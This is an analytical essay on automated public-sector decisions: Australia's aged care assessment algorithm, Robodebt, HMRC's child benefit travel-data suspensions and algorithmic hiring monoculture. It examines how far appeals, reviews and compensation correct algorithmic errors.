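Australia has since given software a much more direct role in its home care programme, Support at Home. An assessor visits or phones an older person and enters information about their health and daily life into the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then assigns a funding level. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the algorithm as rules-based, meaning it applies fixed criteria instead of learning from each new case.

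Since 1 November 2025, assessors have had to accept the funding level set by the Integrated Assessment Tool. The instruction appears in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), released under freedom of information law. Assessors may depart from the tool to recommend certain short-term care or a residential home, but not to change someone's level of ongoing home support. The Aged Care Act requires them to follow the method that the rules prescribe.

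An official called an assessment delegate formally makes the decision. At a Senate hearing in April 2026, senators asked what was left for the delegate to decide. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, the department's Julia Atkinson answered that the delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly. Atkinson said that "the outcome of the algorithm is not the decision taken by the assessor" and that the decision was to run the algorithm. The funding level is therefore still decided automatically.

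Assessors can also type notes into the form, but the algorithm does not use them. The notes help the assessor write a support plan after the tool has set the budget. If an assessor writes that a client's only carer is about to go into hospital, and no scored question covers this, the note can't raise the funding level.

The department has a serious argument for binding its assessors. Officials told the Senate that under the old system, people with similar needs got very different results depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Assessors approved about 20–25% of packages at the highest level nationally, but as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. Letting assessors override freely could bring those differences back.

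But consistency helps people only if the common standard is right, and the department had limited evidence of that. It collected 22,002 assessments in a 2023 trial and hired the consulting firm Taylor Fry to review the data. Taylor Fry said it was prudent to run such a system for a period without letting it determine funding. Its opinion relied partly on the possibility that a human would still make the final decision, and it did not examine whether the tool was good enough to replace one. The department says more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 informed later changes to the algorithm.

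### What the aged care reviews changed

People can ask the department for an internal review. The first figures, from the April hearing, suggested that this rarely helped, but the later figures, which Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, look quite different.

| | April 2026 | Early June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests since November 2025 | about 800 | 989 |
| Finished | 181 | 606 |
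| Decision changed | 24 | 132 |
| Decision affirmed | not given | 92 |
| Withdrawn | not given | 215 |
| No legal standing | not given | 102 |
| Finished, outcome not given | not given | 65 |

By April, the department had changed 13% of the decisions it had finished reviewing. By June the share had risen to 22%, but more than half of the finished reviews had ended because the person withdrew or had no legal standing. Of the 224 decisions the department either affirmed or changed, it changed 59%. The April figure may also have included withdrawals, so it doesn't prove that reviewers almost always sided with the algorithm.

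Demand for reviews also rose. There were 989 requests in about seven months, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old arrangements. The counts cover decisions by assessment organisations, so some requests may not have been about the funding level.

A 59% overturn rate is limited evidence that review works well, because the figures don't include the reasons for the changes and the law restricts what those reasons can be. If the assessor ticked the wrong box about someone's mobility, a reviewer can correct it and get a different result. But if every box is right and the funding is still plainly too low, the reviewer has nothing to correct. An independent tribunal would have the same difficulty, because it would have only the powers of the original decision-maker, who has no discretion.

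This is the first way in which review can fail: the reviewer has to apply the same faulty rule. In that case, a simple formula limits what review can achieve, even for people who do appeal:

share of errors corrected = share caused by wrong information × share of those the reviewer spots

If 40% of the errors come from wrong information and reviewers spot 90% of those, they correct 36% of the errors brought to them. Perfect reviewers would correct 40%. The other 60% would appear in the statistics as decisions that the reviewer had confirmed. (The percentages are invented, since nobody has published the real ones for the aged care tool.)

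The government's first fixes mostly dealt with wrong information. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reports that delegates could now send an assessment back if they found errors. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that critics called a related function, which lets assessors reopen and amend an assessment, a "workaround". With this function, an assessor who thinks the result is wrong can look again for a mistake in the answers, but has no honest way to change the result if there isn't one.

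The tool's assessment of people with motor neurone disease had a fault of the other kind. They can deteriorate very quickly, and the tool repeatedly underestimated how urgent their cases were. On 3 June 2026, the government announced a separate priority pathway for them, which changed the rule for everyone with the disease, including people who had never asked for a review. The change doesn't help people with less well-known conditions that the tool also misjudges.

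### The Ombudsman's report and the new review route

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's report of 26 October 2026, summarised in EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. It also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission, one on explaining automated decisions and offering a way to seek review, the other on having a body to monitor and audit them. The department had published information about the classification algorithm only on 6 October, and it wasn't yet clear whether outside experts could use this to reproduce a person's result.

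Without that, someone who asks for a review can say that the funding is too low but may not be able to say which answer caused this. The report is strong evidence that the procedure for correcting mistakes was poor. It is little evidence of how many mistakes there were, because the Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or estimate how often they were wrong.

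The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The Senate had already passed an opposition bill to restore the override, with only the governing Labor party against it, but a bill must also pass the House of Representatives. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, claimed the change would cost 6 to 11 billion dollars and make people wait around five months for care. Egan calls these figures unsubstantiated. Waiting is a real concern, though, since about 113,150 people were already waiting for an assessment in October 2025.

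Rae promised a narrower change that would let delegates send a case to the head of the department, who could exercise discretion over the result. The minister expected this to help only a "small number of people". The government now plans to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027 and expects to publish an independent review of the tool's classification and priority mechanisms in the first half of that year.

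The new route would be an improvement because it would give at least one person the power to disagree with the algorithm. How much it helps depends on who can start the process. If only a delegate can, an older person has to persuade the official who has just approved the result. Craig Gear, who heads the Older Persons Advocacy Network, welcomed the plan but said the appeal pathways still needed clarification. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) argues that a rights-based system shouldn't depend on older people complaining after the harm has happened. Someone with dementia and no family nearby may be the kind of exceptional case the route is meant for, and may never use it.

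### When reviewers defer to the machine

A reviewer who is free to overrule software may still not do so. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students respond to instrument events in a simulated flight task. All the students saw the same instrument readings, but some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid.

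That experiment involved quick monitoring, whereas a reviewer normally has a file, some time and a person who says the result is wrong. Evidence from public administration is less alarming. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. They found that people did not follow an algorithm's advice more closely than the same advice from a human expert.

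People may still check algorithms poorly, deferring too much to software and experts alike. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person in the case, whether the advice came from software or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, but they took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal became national news, which may have made them more careful than usual.

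Michigan's fraud findings are a real but ambiguous example. Investigators' findings held up much better than those made by software alone, so the investigators evidently added something. But they still approved thousands of findings that the agency could not support. Some may have trusted the computer, and others may have been following the same rules on averaged wages as the software.

Courts deferred to software in the British Post Office scandal, even though they have far more time to review a case. The Post Office's accounting software, Horizon, reported money missing from local branches, and the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The managers could rarely produce that evidence, because the Post Office and its supplier held the records of Horizon's faults.

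A group of managers sued, and in December 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained errors that could make money appear to be missing. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. Horizon kept accounts and did not make decisions about people, so this was not strictly an automated decision. But a benefit recipient faces a similar obstacle if a tribunal treats the agency's calculation as correct until the recipient, who has no access to the software, shows otherwise.

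### A win that settles one case

Even when a reviewer has the power to disagree, uses it and is right, the agency may leave the rule as it is. In March 2017, after the Dutch Council of State had ruled for a parent caught up in one of the fraud investigations, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the benefits office, recommended compensating the other parents in that investigation. The office did not follow her advice.

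A 2024 Commonwealth Ombudsman report on learning from merits review examined how four Australian agencies handle such rulings. Together, the agencies accounted for almost 96% of the tribunal's new cases over eleven months. None had a public, agency-wide commitment to learning from the tribunal. Only Comcare, which handles workers' compensation, and the National Disability Insurance Agency had an internal one.

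In many cases, the agency sent its documents and did not attend the hearing. Some agencies left the tribunal to their in-house lawyers, so the staff who made the original decisions might never learn why a decision had failed. Agencies also made little use of cases they settled before a ruling. Those cases may be the most informative, because an agency is likely to settle when it can see it will lose.

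The Ombudsman recommended that senior executives receive quarterly figures on overturned decisions, settlements and withdrawals, and that agencies identify possible test cases. The tax office, which was not one of the four agencies, has long paid for cases that could settle a question affecting many taxpayers. This funding addresses the problem that nobody with a small loss has enough reason to pay for such a case alone.

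### Income apportionment after FTXB

The dispute over income apportionment shows why a test case needs a binding result. Before December 2020, benefits depended on when people earned their wages, but payslips often covered different dates from the benefit fortnights. Officials used income apportionment to allocate earnings to fortnights, spreading the pay evenly over the days each payslip covered.

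Suppose a payslip for 1–14 March shows $700, and the person's benefit fortnight began on 8 March. Apportionment puts $350 in the earlier fortnight and $350 in the later one. If the person worked only in the first week of March, all $700 belonged in the earlier fortnight, so the earlier benefit would be too high and the later one too low. The errors are usually smaller than Robodebt's, but the principle is similar.

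In August 2024, the tribunal ruled in a case known as FTXB. The Ombudsman says the ruling cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services was recalculating old debts. On 23 October, the department announced that it would review the affected debts under its own interpretation of the law, not the tribunal's.

Unlike the officials behind Robodebt, the department said this openly. Its point was also reasonable, since tribunal rulings do not bind an agency in other people's cases and some first-level rulings had agreed with the department. But when it recalculated a person's debt that autumn, it used the interpretation that the tribunal had just rejected, and that person would have had to appeal too to have the tribunal's interpretation applied.

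Few people appealed or complained. Services Australia's *Question on notice no. 127* (2024) counts 531 formal appeals and 530 complaints potentially related to income apportionment since October 2023. The method had affected debts going back to 2003, and the government later put the number of people affected in the millions.

The Full Federal Court ruled on the question in July 2025, in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services*. The government then set up a scheme offering people up to 600 dollars each, and Parliament ended the dispute by changing the law that the department had misapplied, which made past use of the method valid. People who had been waiting for a recalculation could then gain much less from arguing that the method had been invalid.

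Australia's new tribunal is better equipped to handle such disputes than its predecessor. Its president can send an important question to a special panel, and other members must take the panel's guidance decisions into account. This should reduce contradictory rulings, although an agency can still decline to apply a ruling to people who haven't appealed.

### Mashaw's case for quality control

In *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974), the American law professor Jerry Mashaw argued that appeals are a poor way to control the quality of benefit decisions. Four years earlier, *Goldberg v. Kelly* had guaranteed welfare recipients a hearing. Mashaw thought lawyers were relying too heavily on hearings to make a mass system accurate.

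Claimants choose which cases reviewers see, and they are often ill-equipped to recognise a mistake or argue about it, so the appealed cases are a poor sample of all the mistakes. Appeals also come only from people who think they were paid too little, since those who were paid too much have no reason to appeal. An agency that learned only from appeals would therefore never hear about its overpayments.

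A hearing is also designed to decide what one person should get. The reviewer doesn't need to find out whether the original error came from a tired official, a badly worded form or a rule that misjudges thousands of people. Mashaw wanted agencies themselves to check samples of decisions, trace the causes of errors and change how they worked. He argued that fair procedure should include this kind of management as well as a right to be heard.

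Mashaw's argument applies even better to software than to the offices he wrote about, because an agency that traces a program's error to its cause can correct every similar case.

Quality control can also fail. In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Daniel Ho, Cassandra Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) studied a programme at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals that picked draft decisions at random for an extra check. The random selection let them compare checked decisions with unchecked ones. The check had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often a court then sent the decision back. Checking a sample improves decisions only if the checkers apply the standard a court would and somebody acts on what they find.

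Appeals also let a claimant argue that the agency's standard is itself wrong. An internal check can't do this, because the agency chooses what its checkers look for. The Dutch benefits office, for example, would presumably have marked an all-or-nothing demand as correct. Mashaw's argument is a good reason not to rely on appeals alone, but it doesn't justify doing without them.

### When a challenge changed the rule

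Some challenges to individual decisions have changed the rule for everyone. In Britain, software calculates Universal Credit, a monthly benefit, from the wages an employer reports during each monthly assessment period. Danielle Johnson and three other working mothers were paid around the end of the month. When payday moved because of a weekend or holiday, two months' pay could fall in one assessment period and none in the next.

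People with children can earn a certain amount each month before their benefit falls. When the women received two wages in one period, they could use that allowance only once, and they lost it in the period without wages. Every figure in the calculation was accurate, so a reviewer checking the inputs would have found no error.

The Department for Work and Pensions defended the method partly by arguing that exceptions would complicate an automated system. In June 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that the department's failure to make an exception was irrational, which claimants very rarely manage to prove. The department changed the regulations that November, so other people paid monthly no longer had to bring their own cases.

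An American case is closer to the aged care dispute. In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm to set the hours of home care that disabled people received under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Nurses had previously used their own judgement. Many people lost hours although their condition had not improved, and the nurses could not change the result.

Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of a group of them, including Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy. In 2018, a state judge stopped the state from using the algorithm because it had not properly told the public before adopting it. The ruling also ended its use for people who had not sued, although the judge did not have to decide whether the algorithm measured need correctly. The state later introduced a different assessment system.

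In both the Arkansas and Dutch cases, lawyers challenged the rule used to make the decisions instead of one result, and a court could make the government stop using it. Someone reviewing an individual decision usually can't consider such a challenge or stop the rule's use. The successes were also slow, with the Arkansas algorithm lasting more than two years and the Dutch all-or-nothing approach most of a decade. Defenders of the reversibility criterion who expect appeals to correct wrong decisions within weeks can therefore cite cases of wrong information, where a reviewer only has to fix the record, but not cases where the rule used to make the decision is at fault.

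## How do small errors add up at scale?

Suppose an agency's software makes a million decisions a year and gets 2% of them wrong, at a cost of 300 dollars to each person affected. (The figures are invented.) That makes 20,000 wrong decisions. If 70% of these people notice, 10% of those contest the decision and reviewers overturn 60% of the wrong decisions that reach them, appeals undo:

20,000 × 70% × 10% × 60% = 840 wrong decisions

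The other 19,160 stand, and they cost people about 5.7 million dollars a year.

Before the agency bought the software, its officials made 20,000 decisions a year and got 5% of them wrong. They were less accurate than the software, but they made only 1,000 mistakes. Even if nobody ever corrected any of those, the agency would have to correct at least 19,000 of the software's 20,000 errors, or 95%, to leave no more uncorrected than before. If it relied on appeals alone, more than 98% of people would have to get through each of the three steps.

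The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Errors left standing | Annual cost to people |
|---|---|---|
| none | 19,160 | 5.75 million dollars |
| everyone affected notices | 18,800 | 5.64 million |
| reviewers overturn every wrong decision they see | 18,600 | 5.58 million |
| everyone who notices contests | 11,600 | 3.48 million |
| the software gets 1% wrong | 9,580 | 2.87 million |
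| the software makes half as many decisions | 9,580 | 2.87 million |
| each error costs 150 dollars | 19,160 | 2.87 million |

Of the three steps in an appeal, contesting the decision matters most because so few people do it. But halving the error rate helps more than persuading everyone who notices a mistake to appeal. Raising the share of people who complete any one of the three steps by a tenth reduces the total loss by about 0.4%, while reducing the error rate, the number of decisions or the loss per error by a tenth reduces it by 10%. The same proportional improvement in appeals would help as much as one in accuracy only if appeals already corrected half of all errors.

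### What officials would have got wrong

The comparison with the officials is unfair if somebody has to make all million decisions anyway. Officials would make 50,000 mistakes at a 5% error rate, and the software would make 20,000 at 2%, even if nobody appealed. The software can make up to two and a half times as many decisions as the officials (5% ÷ 2%) before it makes more mistakes in total. In the example, it makes fifty times as many. The number of reviews under Robodebt also grew about fiftyfold, and most of the extra reviews would not otherwise have happened.

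Human error can be large. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88%. If the two judges heard similar cases, their error rates must add up to at least 83%, whatever share of the applicants deserved asylum. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) reports that when two underwriters at one insurance company priced the same case, their figures typically differed by 55%.

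Deciding asylum cases and pricing insurance require much more judgement than adding up payslips, so these figures probably overstate how often a benefits official gets a payment wrong. Michigan's fraud findings are a closer comparison. The agency later reversed 44% of the uncontested findings in which an investigator took part, about half the reversal rate for findings made by software alone.

An agency that defends its software by pointing to human error needs to have measured the error rates of both its software and its staff, and many may not have. Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022) warn in *De-Risking Automated Decisions* that an organisation without ways to audit its human decisions may be "in the dark" about their quality. They add that staff who deal with customers routinely use common sense to catch bad instructions, and that an organisation loses this protection when it automates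 the work.

The reply that humans also make mistakes is strong when software takes over decisions that officials were already making and a fair test shows that it makes fewer mistakes than they do, but weak when the decisions would not be made without automation.

### One fault, many errors

Officials' mistakes tend to be scattered. One official might misread a date, while another misplaces a payslip. A program applies the same rule to everyone, so its errors are often correlated, which matters even if the average number of errors is the same.

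Two programs could each make a million decisions a year and average 20,000 errors. The first has an independent 2% chance of getting each decision wrong, so in nearly every year it makes between 19,700 and 20,300 errors. The second usually makes none, but in one year out of ten a faulty rule gives 200,000 people the wrong decision. An agency could easily run the second program for five years, find no errors and conclude that it is perfect.

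In a bad year, the losses are $60 million instead of $6 million. If people appeal at the same rate as before, there are 14,000 valid appeals instead of 1,400, and probably too few reviewers to handle them. Each appeal then takes longer, as it did in Michigan. Correlated errors can therefore slow down appeals when the most people need them.

A low error rate can also hide a group for whom the software is nearly always wrong. Suppose the 20,000 errors all concern people whose employers changed names, as the cleaner's did, and the software gets every one of their cases wrong. It would still be 98% accurate overall. Someone who checked 100 random decisions would find about two mistakes, and might not ask what they had in common.

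### The same household every time

The total number of wrong decisions also doesn't show how many of them affect the same people. Suppose the million decisions concern 200,000 households, with five decisions per household each year. If the errors occur at random, about 770 households get more than one wrong decision, and almost certainly none gets five.

But if the software misreads irregular wages, it may make the same mistake about the same household every time. The 20,000 errors could then affect just 4,000 households, which would lose 1,500 dollars each. The total loss before appeals is 6 million dollars in both cases, and each decision still looks low-stakes by itself.

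The cleaner might also deal with several agencies. If her benefit, rent support and tax all depend on the same wrong wage record, each agency may honestly classify its own error as small, and none of them adds up her total loss. She may have to contest each decision separately, with different forms and deadlines. An agency therefore can't reliably judge that a decision is low-stakes unless somebody checks the other decisions made about her household.

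### Rejected everywhere

A job applicant can normally make up for one wrong rejection by applying elsewhere, so the rejection is in a sense reversible without an appeal. But this works only if the next employer might judge the applicant differently, and many employers now buy their screening software from the same few companies. Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture. Rishi Bommasani, Connor Toups, Kathleen Creel and others warned in papers from 2022 and 2023 that it could shut the same people out everywhere.

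*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers that used the hiring company pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks, and machine-learning models then recommended whom to consider. There were 555 models for 1,746 positions, so many positions shared a model. Pymetrics reused each person's results for up to 330 days, so even different models based their recommendations on the same game results.

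On average, the models recommended against 42% of applications. If each result were independent, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would fail at all four, but 10% did. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% failed at all ten, compared with about one in 6,000 if results were independent. My rough estimates multiply averages and ignore differences between positions, but Bommasani and colleagues allowed for those differences and still found many more people failing at every position than chance would explain.

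They also analysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. These companies probably had little screening software in common, and the number of applicants rejected everywhere matched the number expected by chance. But the experiment also differed in covering only entry-level jobs and counting calls from employers, so the comparison can't prove that the shared vendor caused the difference.

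When Bommasani and colleagues had 495 models assess 939 applicants, even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations, but most people could never apply that widely. In a more realistic simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the results had been independent. The study did not test whether the games predict job performance, and someone rejected for ten positions may have been unsuitable for all of them, so the rejections were not necessarily errors.

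Monoculture can also make decisions worse on average. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed this in a 2021 model of two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can use its own algorithm or a shared one that is more accurate. Under certain conditions, each firm prefers the shared algorithm whatever the other does, yet they would make better hires on average if each used its own. Two independent algorithms together contain more information than one, even if each is less accurate.

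Raghavan has since argued that the worry about exclusion is exaggerated. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one however many algorithms the firms use. A candidate rejected by one firm may also still be hired by the next, because the first firm's favourite is no longer available and the runner-up may now be at the top of the list.

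This is a good argument about hiring, but it holds only if the number of jobs is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every firm hired anyone who scored above a set threshold, more people would find work with many algorithms than with one. Most benefits work like that, because anyone who meets the conditions is entitled to the money. An agency that wrongly refuses the cleaner doesn't pay somebody else instead. If several agencies share a faulty record, their mistakes can add to the number of people who go without.

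### British child benefit and the missing return flights

In 2025, gaps in one set of travel records led Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), to stop child benefit for thousands of families who were entitled to it. HMRC pays the benefit to about 6.9 million families, who normally have to live in the UK. That August, it began using flight data from the Home Office, the interior ministry, to look for parents who seemed to have left the country and not returned. By October, it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants and asked them to prove where they lived.

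HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), told Parliament's Treasury Committee in September that, by 27 July, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 of these claimants as eligible and about 9,300 as ineligible. Roughly six in ten of the suspensions had therefore been wrong.

A pilot in 2024 had gone better. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), staff first checked payroll records and removed anyone who was evidently still working in the UK. Of the people whose payments HMRC then suspended, 39% proved eligible. For the full launch, HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process because experienced staff weren't available and it thought the check was too complicated for temporary workers. The flight data also covered the previous five years instead of one, which HMRC discovered only after the launch.

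HMRC knew that the travel records had gaps. Airlines supplied passengers' details before departure, so a family that cancelled its holiday could appear to have left the country. The data did not cover ferry or train journeys. People who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin seemed to have stayed abroad, because there are no passport checks at the Irish land border. The Irish Times' *Northern Irish parents have child support payments frozen in error* (2025) describes a Belfast nurse, Mark Toal, whose child benefit HMRC stopped in October 2025 after a family holiday in 2022.

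In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 claimants investigated (90%) were eligible. The pilot had already shown an error rate of almost 80% there, according to The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate*. This was hard to see in the overall figure of 39% because so few of the people in the pilot lived there.

Before the launch, HMRC estimated that the eligible people affected would make up less than 1% of all recipients and would face a "small additional administrational burden". The percentage was correct, since 14,400 is 0.2% of 6.9 million. But many of these parents lost a regular payment without warning and then received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, so the percentage of recipients affected was a poor measure of whether the plan was safe.

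### Who noticed, and how quickly

The parents noticed the errors first. HMRC handled 132 calls about the investigation in the week of 15 September and 3,205 in the week of 27 October. Formal complaints about child benefit did not increase, so an agency that watched only complaints would have missed the problem. The Detail's *HMRC crackdown wrongly targets Northern Irish families using Dublin Airport* (2025) then made the errors public, and members of Parliament took up the issue.

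The National Audit Office says HMRC realised around mid-October that it had to act. Yet HMRC opened 5,240 new investigations in the week of 20 October, more than in any other week, and did not stop until the end of the month. When an agency can suspend thousands of payments a week, a short delay in stopping a known fault affects thousands of families.

The repair was fairly quick after that. HMRC brought back a simpler payroll check, which it had used to restore 5,327 payments automatically by mid-November. It let other parents confirm their eligibility by phone without sending documents. By mid-November, HMRC had finished 76% of the cases it found to be eligible, and by the end of December it had finished 93%. It paid the missing money, apologised and gave 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

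HMRC's suspensions are better evidence for the reversibility rule than Robodebt, because HMRC reversed most of the known errors within weeks or a few months. Formal challenges played only a small part in the corrections. By the end of April 2026, HMRC had received about 300 requests to reconsider a decision, compared with 14,400 suspensions it found to be wrong.

The true number of wrong decisions could be somewhat higher or lower. HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, so some of the 9,300 "ineligible" claimants may have been living in the UK. But the National Audit Office thinks accepting confirmation by phone probably made it easier to pass, so some people who passed may have moved abroad.

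HMRC also says that staff made the decisions, with no automated decision-making. Staff could take some circumstances into account, such as a request for more time. But after HMRC removed the payroll check, staff had much less information with which to question the travel record before stopping a payment. The case is therefore a borderline example of automated decision-making, though the errors had the same kind of common cause.

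The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most other British benefits, is considering using the same travel data. A family with a missing return flight could then lose several payments because of one gap in the records. Sharing information could also help the family if evidence that satisfied one department also satisfied the other. Marks says HMRC is planning steps to avoid investigating the same people again for the same reason.

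### One repair for everyone

Defenders of automation have a strong reply to worries about correlated errors. An agency that finds a faulty rule can fix it for everyone at once, which it couldn't do with thousands of unrelated human mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point about hiring, where discrimination may be easier to detect and remove if a single algorithm produces every result.

A good example is a British tax error so small that hardly anyone would have appealed. When HMRC works out a pensioner's taxable income for the year, it should count one week of state pension at the old rate and 51 weeks at the new one, but its systems counted all 52 at the new rate. In 2025–26, the full new state pension rose from £221.20 to £230.25 a week, so the mistake would have added £9.05 to a pensioner's taxable income and, at the basic rate of 20%, £1.81 to their tax.

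The error went back to 2010–11 and may have affected 3.1 million pensioners in 2024–25 alone, according to Ross Martin's *HMRC apologises for State Pension tax calculation error*. HMRC disclosed the error in July 2026 and said it would consider past overpayments case by case. Two months later, Marks (2026) announced in a letter that HMRC would find and repay the people affected without waiting for them to claim. About 3.2 million people should get back £19.3 million, or around £6 each.

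Individual appeals could not have done this at a reasonable cost. But the automatic repayments go back only to 2020–21, because HMRC says it lacks the data to correct earlier years reliably. People who overpaid before then have to ask for a review and provide evidence, and few will do that for two pounds a year.

The pension error also lasted about fifteen years, whereas HMRC recognised the child benefit problem about two months after the launch. Parents phoned because a whole payment had disappeared. A pensioner who paid £1.81 too much was unlikely to notice and had little reason to call. A fault that affects many people can therefore last longer when each person loses less, unless the agency checks its own calculations.

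Repairing the rule also corrects only the errors that rule caused. In the example at the start, if one fault caused 80% of the software's 20,000 errors and the agency found it and corrected all of those, 4,000 errors would remain. Appeals would correct 4.2% of them, leaving 3,832, still almost four times as many as the officials made. To match the officials, the agency would have to trace and repair the faults behind about 95% of the errors. It would also have to be willing to make those repairs, which the officials who ran Robodebt were not.

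An agency can limit the damage by starting slowly. When HMRC resumed its child benefit checks in March 2026, it took on 50 new cases a week, restored the payroll check at the start and gave people a chance to reply before suspending their payments. Taking two more weeks to spot a fault would have exposed about 10,000 more families to it at the October peak of about 5,000 cases a week, compared with 100 at the new rate.

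## Does reversing a decision undo the harm?

An agency that cancels a wrong decision can refund the money and correct the record, but that won't return a home a family lost in the meantime or help a debtor who has since died. How much harm remains depends largely on how long the reversal took and how much money the person had at the start.

### How long a household can wait

Suppose an agency wrongly withholds $500 from each of two households and repays it six months later. The first household has $5,000 in savings and uses that money to pay its bills. At 4% annual interest, the delay costs it $10, which the agency can easily add to the repayment.

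The second household has 200 dollars in savings and needs another 300 for the rent. It takes out a short-term loan that costs 15 dollars per 100 every fortnight, and for six months it can afford the fees but can't repay the loan. That comes to 585 dollars in fees. The agency's 510 dollars then clears the loan and restores the savings, but the household is still 575 dollars worse off, which is more than the agency withheld in the first place. If nobody will lend it the money, it falls behind with the rent and may face eviction. (All these figures are invented.)

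When an agency underpays someone every fortnight, the time limit is easy to calculate:

weeks until the savings run out = savings ÷ weekly shortfall

If an agency sets a cleaner's benefit 40 dollars a fortnight too low, she is short 20 dollars a week, and 240 dollars in savings will cover the gap for 12 weeks. If the agency corrects the mistake in week 8, she gets her savings back and has lost little else. If the correction takes 60 weeks, she has to borrow or go without 960 dollars after her savings run out. The same decision is easy to reverse for the first 12 weeks but does lasting damage after that.

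Agencies usually know how long their appeals take, but not how long each person can wait. Many benefits go only to people with little income and few savings, so the people who depend on them tend to be the least able to wait. George Eldridge's family lost its home while he waited, according to the dissent in *Mathews v. Eldridge*.

### What Australia paid back

From May 2020, the Australian government refunded $746 million in Robodebt payments to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. That reversed the decisions themselves almost completely, but late. According to the Royal Commission's overview in the Tasmanian Times, the scheme's unfairness and cruelty became apparent at the beginning of 2017. Someone who had paid by then waited more than three years for a refund.

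Some people had raised the money in ways a refund couldn't fully undo. They "took out loans, depleted their superannuation, or used credit cards", according to the report, as quoted in Information Age. (Superannuation is Australia's retirement savings system.) A refund of 2,000 dollars doesn't cover credit card interest, or the returns the money would have earned in a retirement fund.

SBS News' *'We're not bad people'* describes how Nicole Hibbert-Smith received a letter in 2016 demanding nearly $3,000. She collected the evidence the department wanted, it recalculated the debt, and she borrowed money to pay it. She said this left her unable to claim compensation, even though she had joined the class action. One possible reason is that the government refunded only debts based on averaging, and hers no longer was because she had given the department the evidence it asked for.

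The class action ended in a settlement in November 2020, with $112 million in compensation. About 45% of the recipients got less than $100, according to government data in SBS News' *The Robodebt inquiry made this 'reluctant' call on victims' compensation*. Interest alone might come to about that much (5% a year on $600 for three years is $90), which would leave almost nothing to compensate for worry or illness.

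Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, considered whether the government should compensate people for those harms too. In 2023 she reached the "reluctant conclusion" that a general scheme was impractical, because no single set of criteria would fit everyone. Examining each person's circumstances would have had "astronomic" administration costs, according to the report as quoted in The Conversation. Holmes thought it better to spend the money on raising benefits.

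Kristin O'Connell of the Antipoverty Centre, a campaign group, objected that many of the people affected no longer received benefits, so higher payments would not reach them. She also argued that a government that had done harm on this scale should accept a complicated task. Her first objection is hard to answer. But if Holmes was right about the cost, the reversibility rule has a serious problem, because money might in principle make up for much of the harm, yet working out how much each person should get can cost too much to be worth doing. AAP News mentions an existing scheme for victims of defective administration, but people would have to apply to it individually, so compensation would again depend on who applies.

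The inquiry's evidence did lead to more compensation. Lawyers successfully appealed the first settlement, which did not account for what the Royal Commission later uncovered. On 23 June 2026, the Federal Court approved a further settlement of $548.5 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 registered claimants will share $475 million of it, an average of $3,800 each, compared with an earlier average refund of about $1,960. The claimants and the refund recipients aren't the same group, and settlements also reflect each side's chances in court, but the comparison suggests that the money wrongly taken was only part of the damage.

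Without a change in the law, this compensation could have reduced claimants' benefits. Under the invented rules in the earlier Robodebt example, a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $300 a fortnight. If the agency counted $3,800 as one fortnight's income, it could cut that fortnight's benefit by up to $1,750. The government therefore announced a law to exempt the payments from tax and income tests. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that claimants should receive the money before the end of 2026, ten years after the scheme's full launch.

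SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That figure probably includes the written-off debts, since those debts and the two settlements add up to $2.41 billion. If so, it is a poor measure of what the repair cost, because nobody had established that people owed that money.

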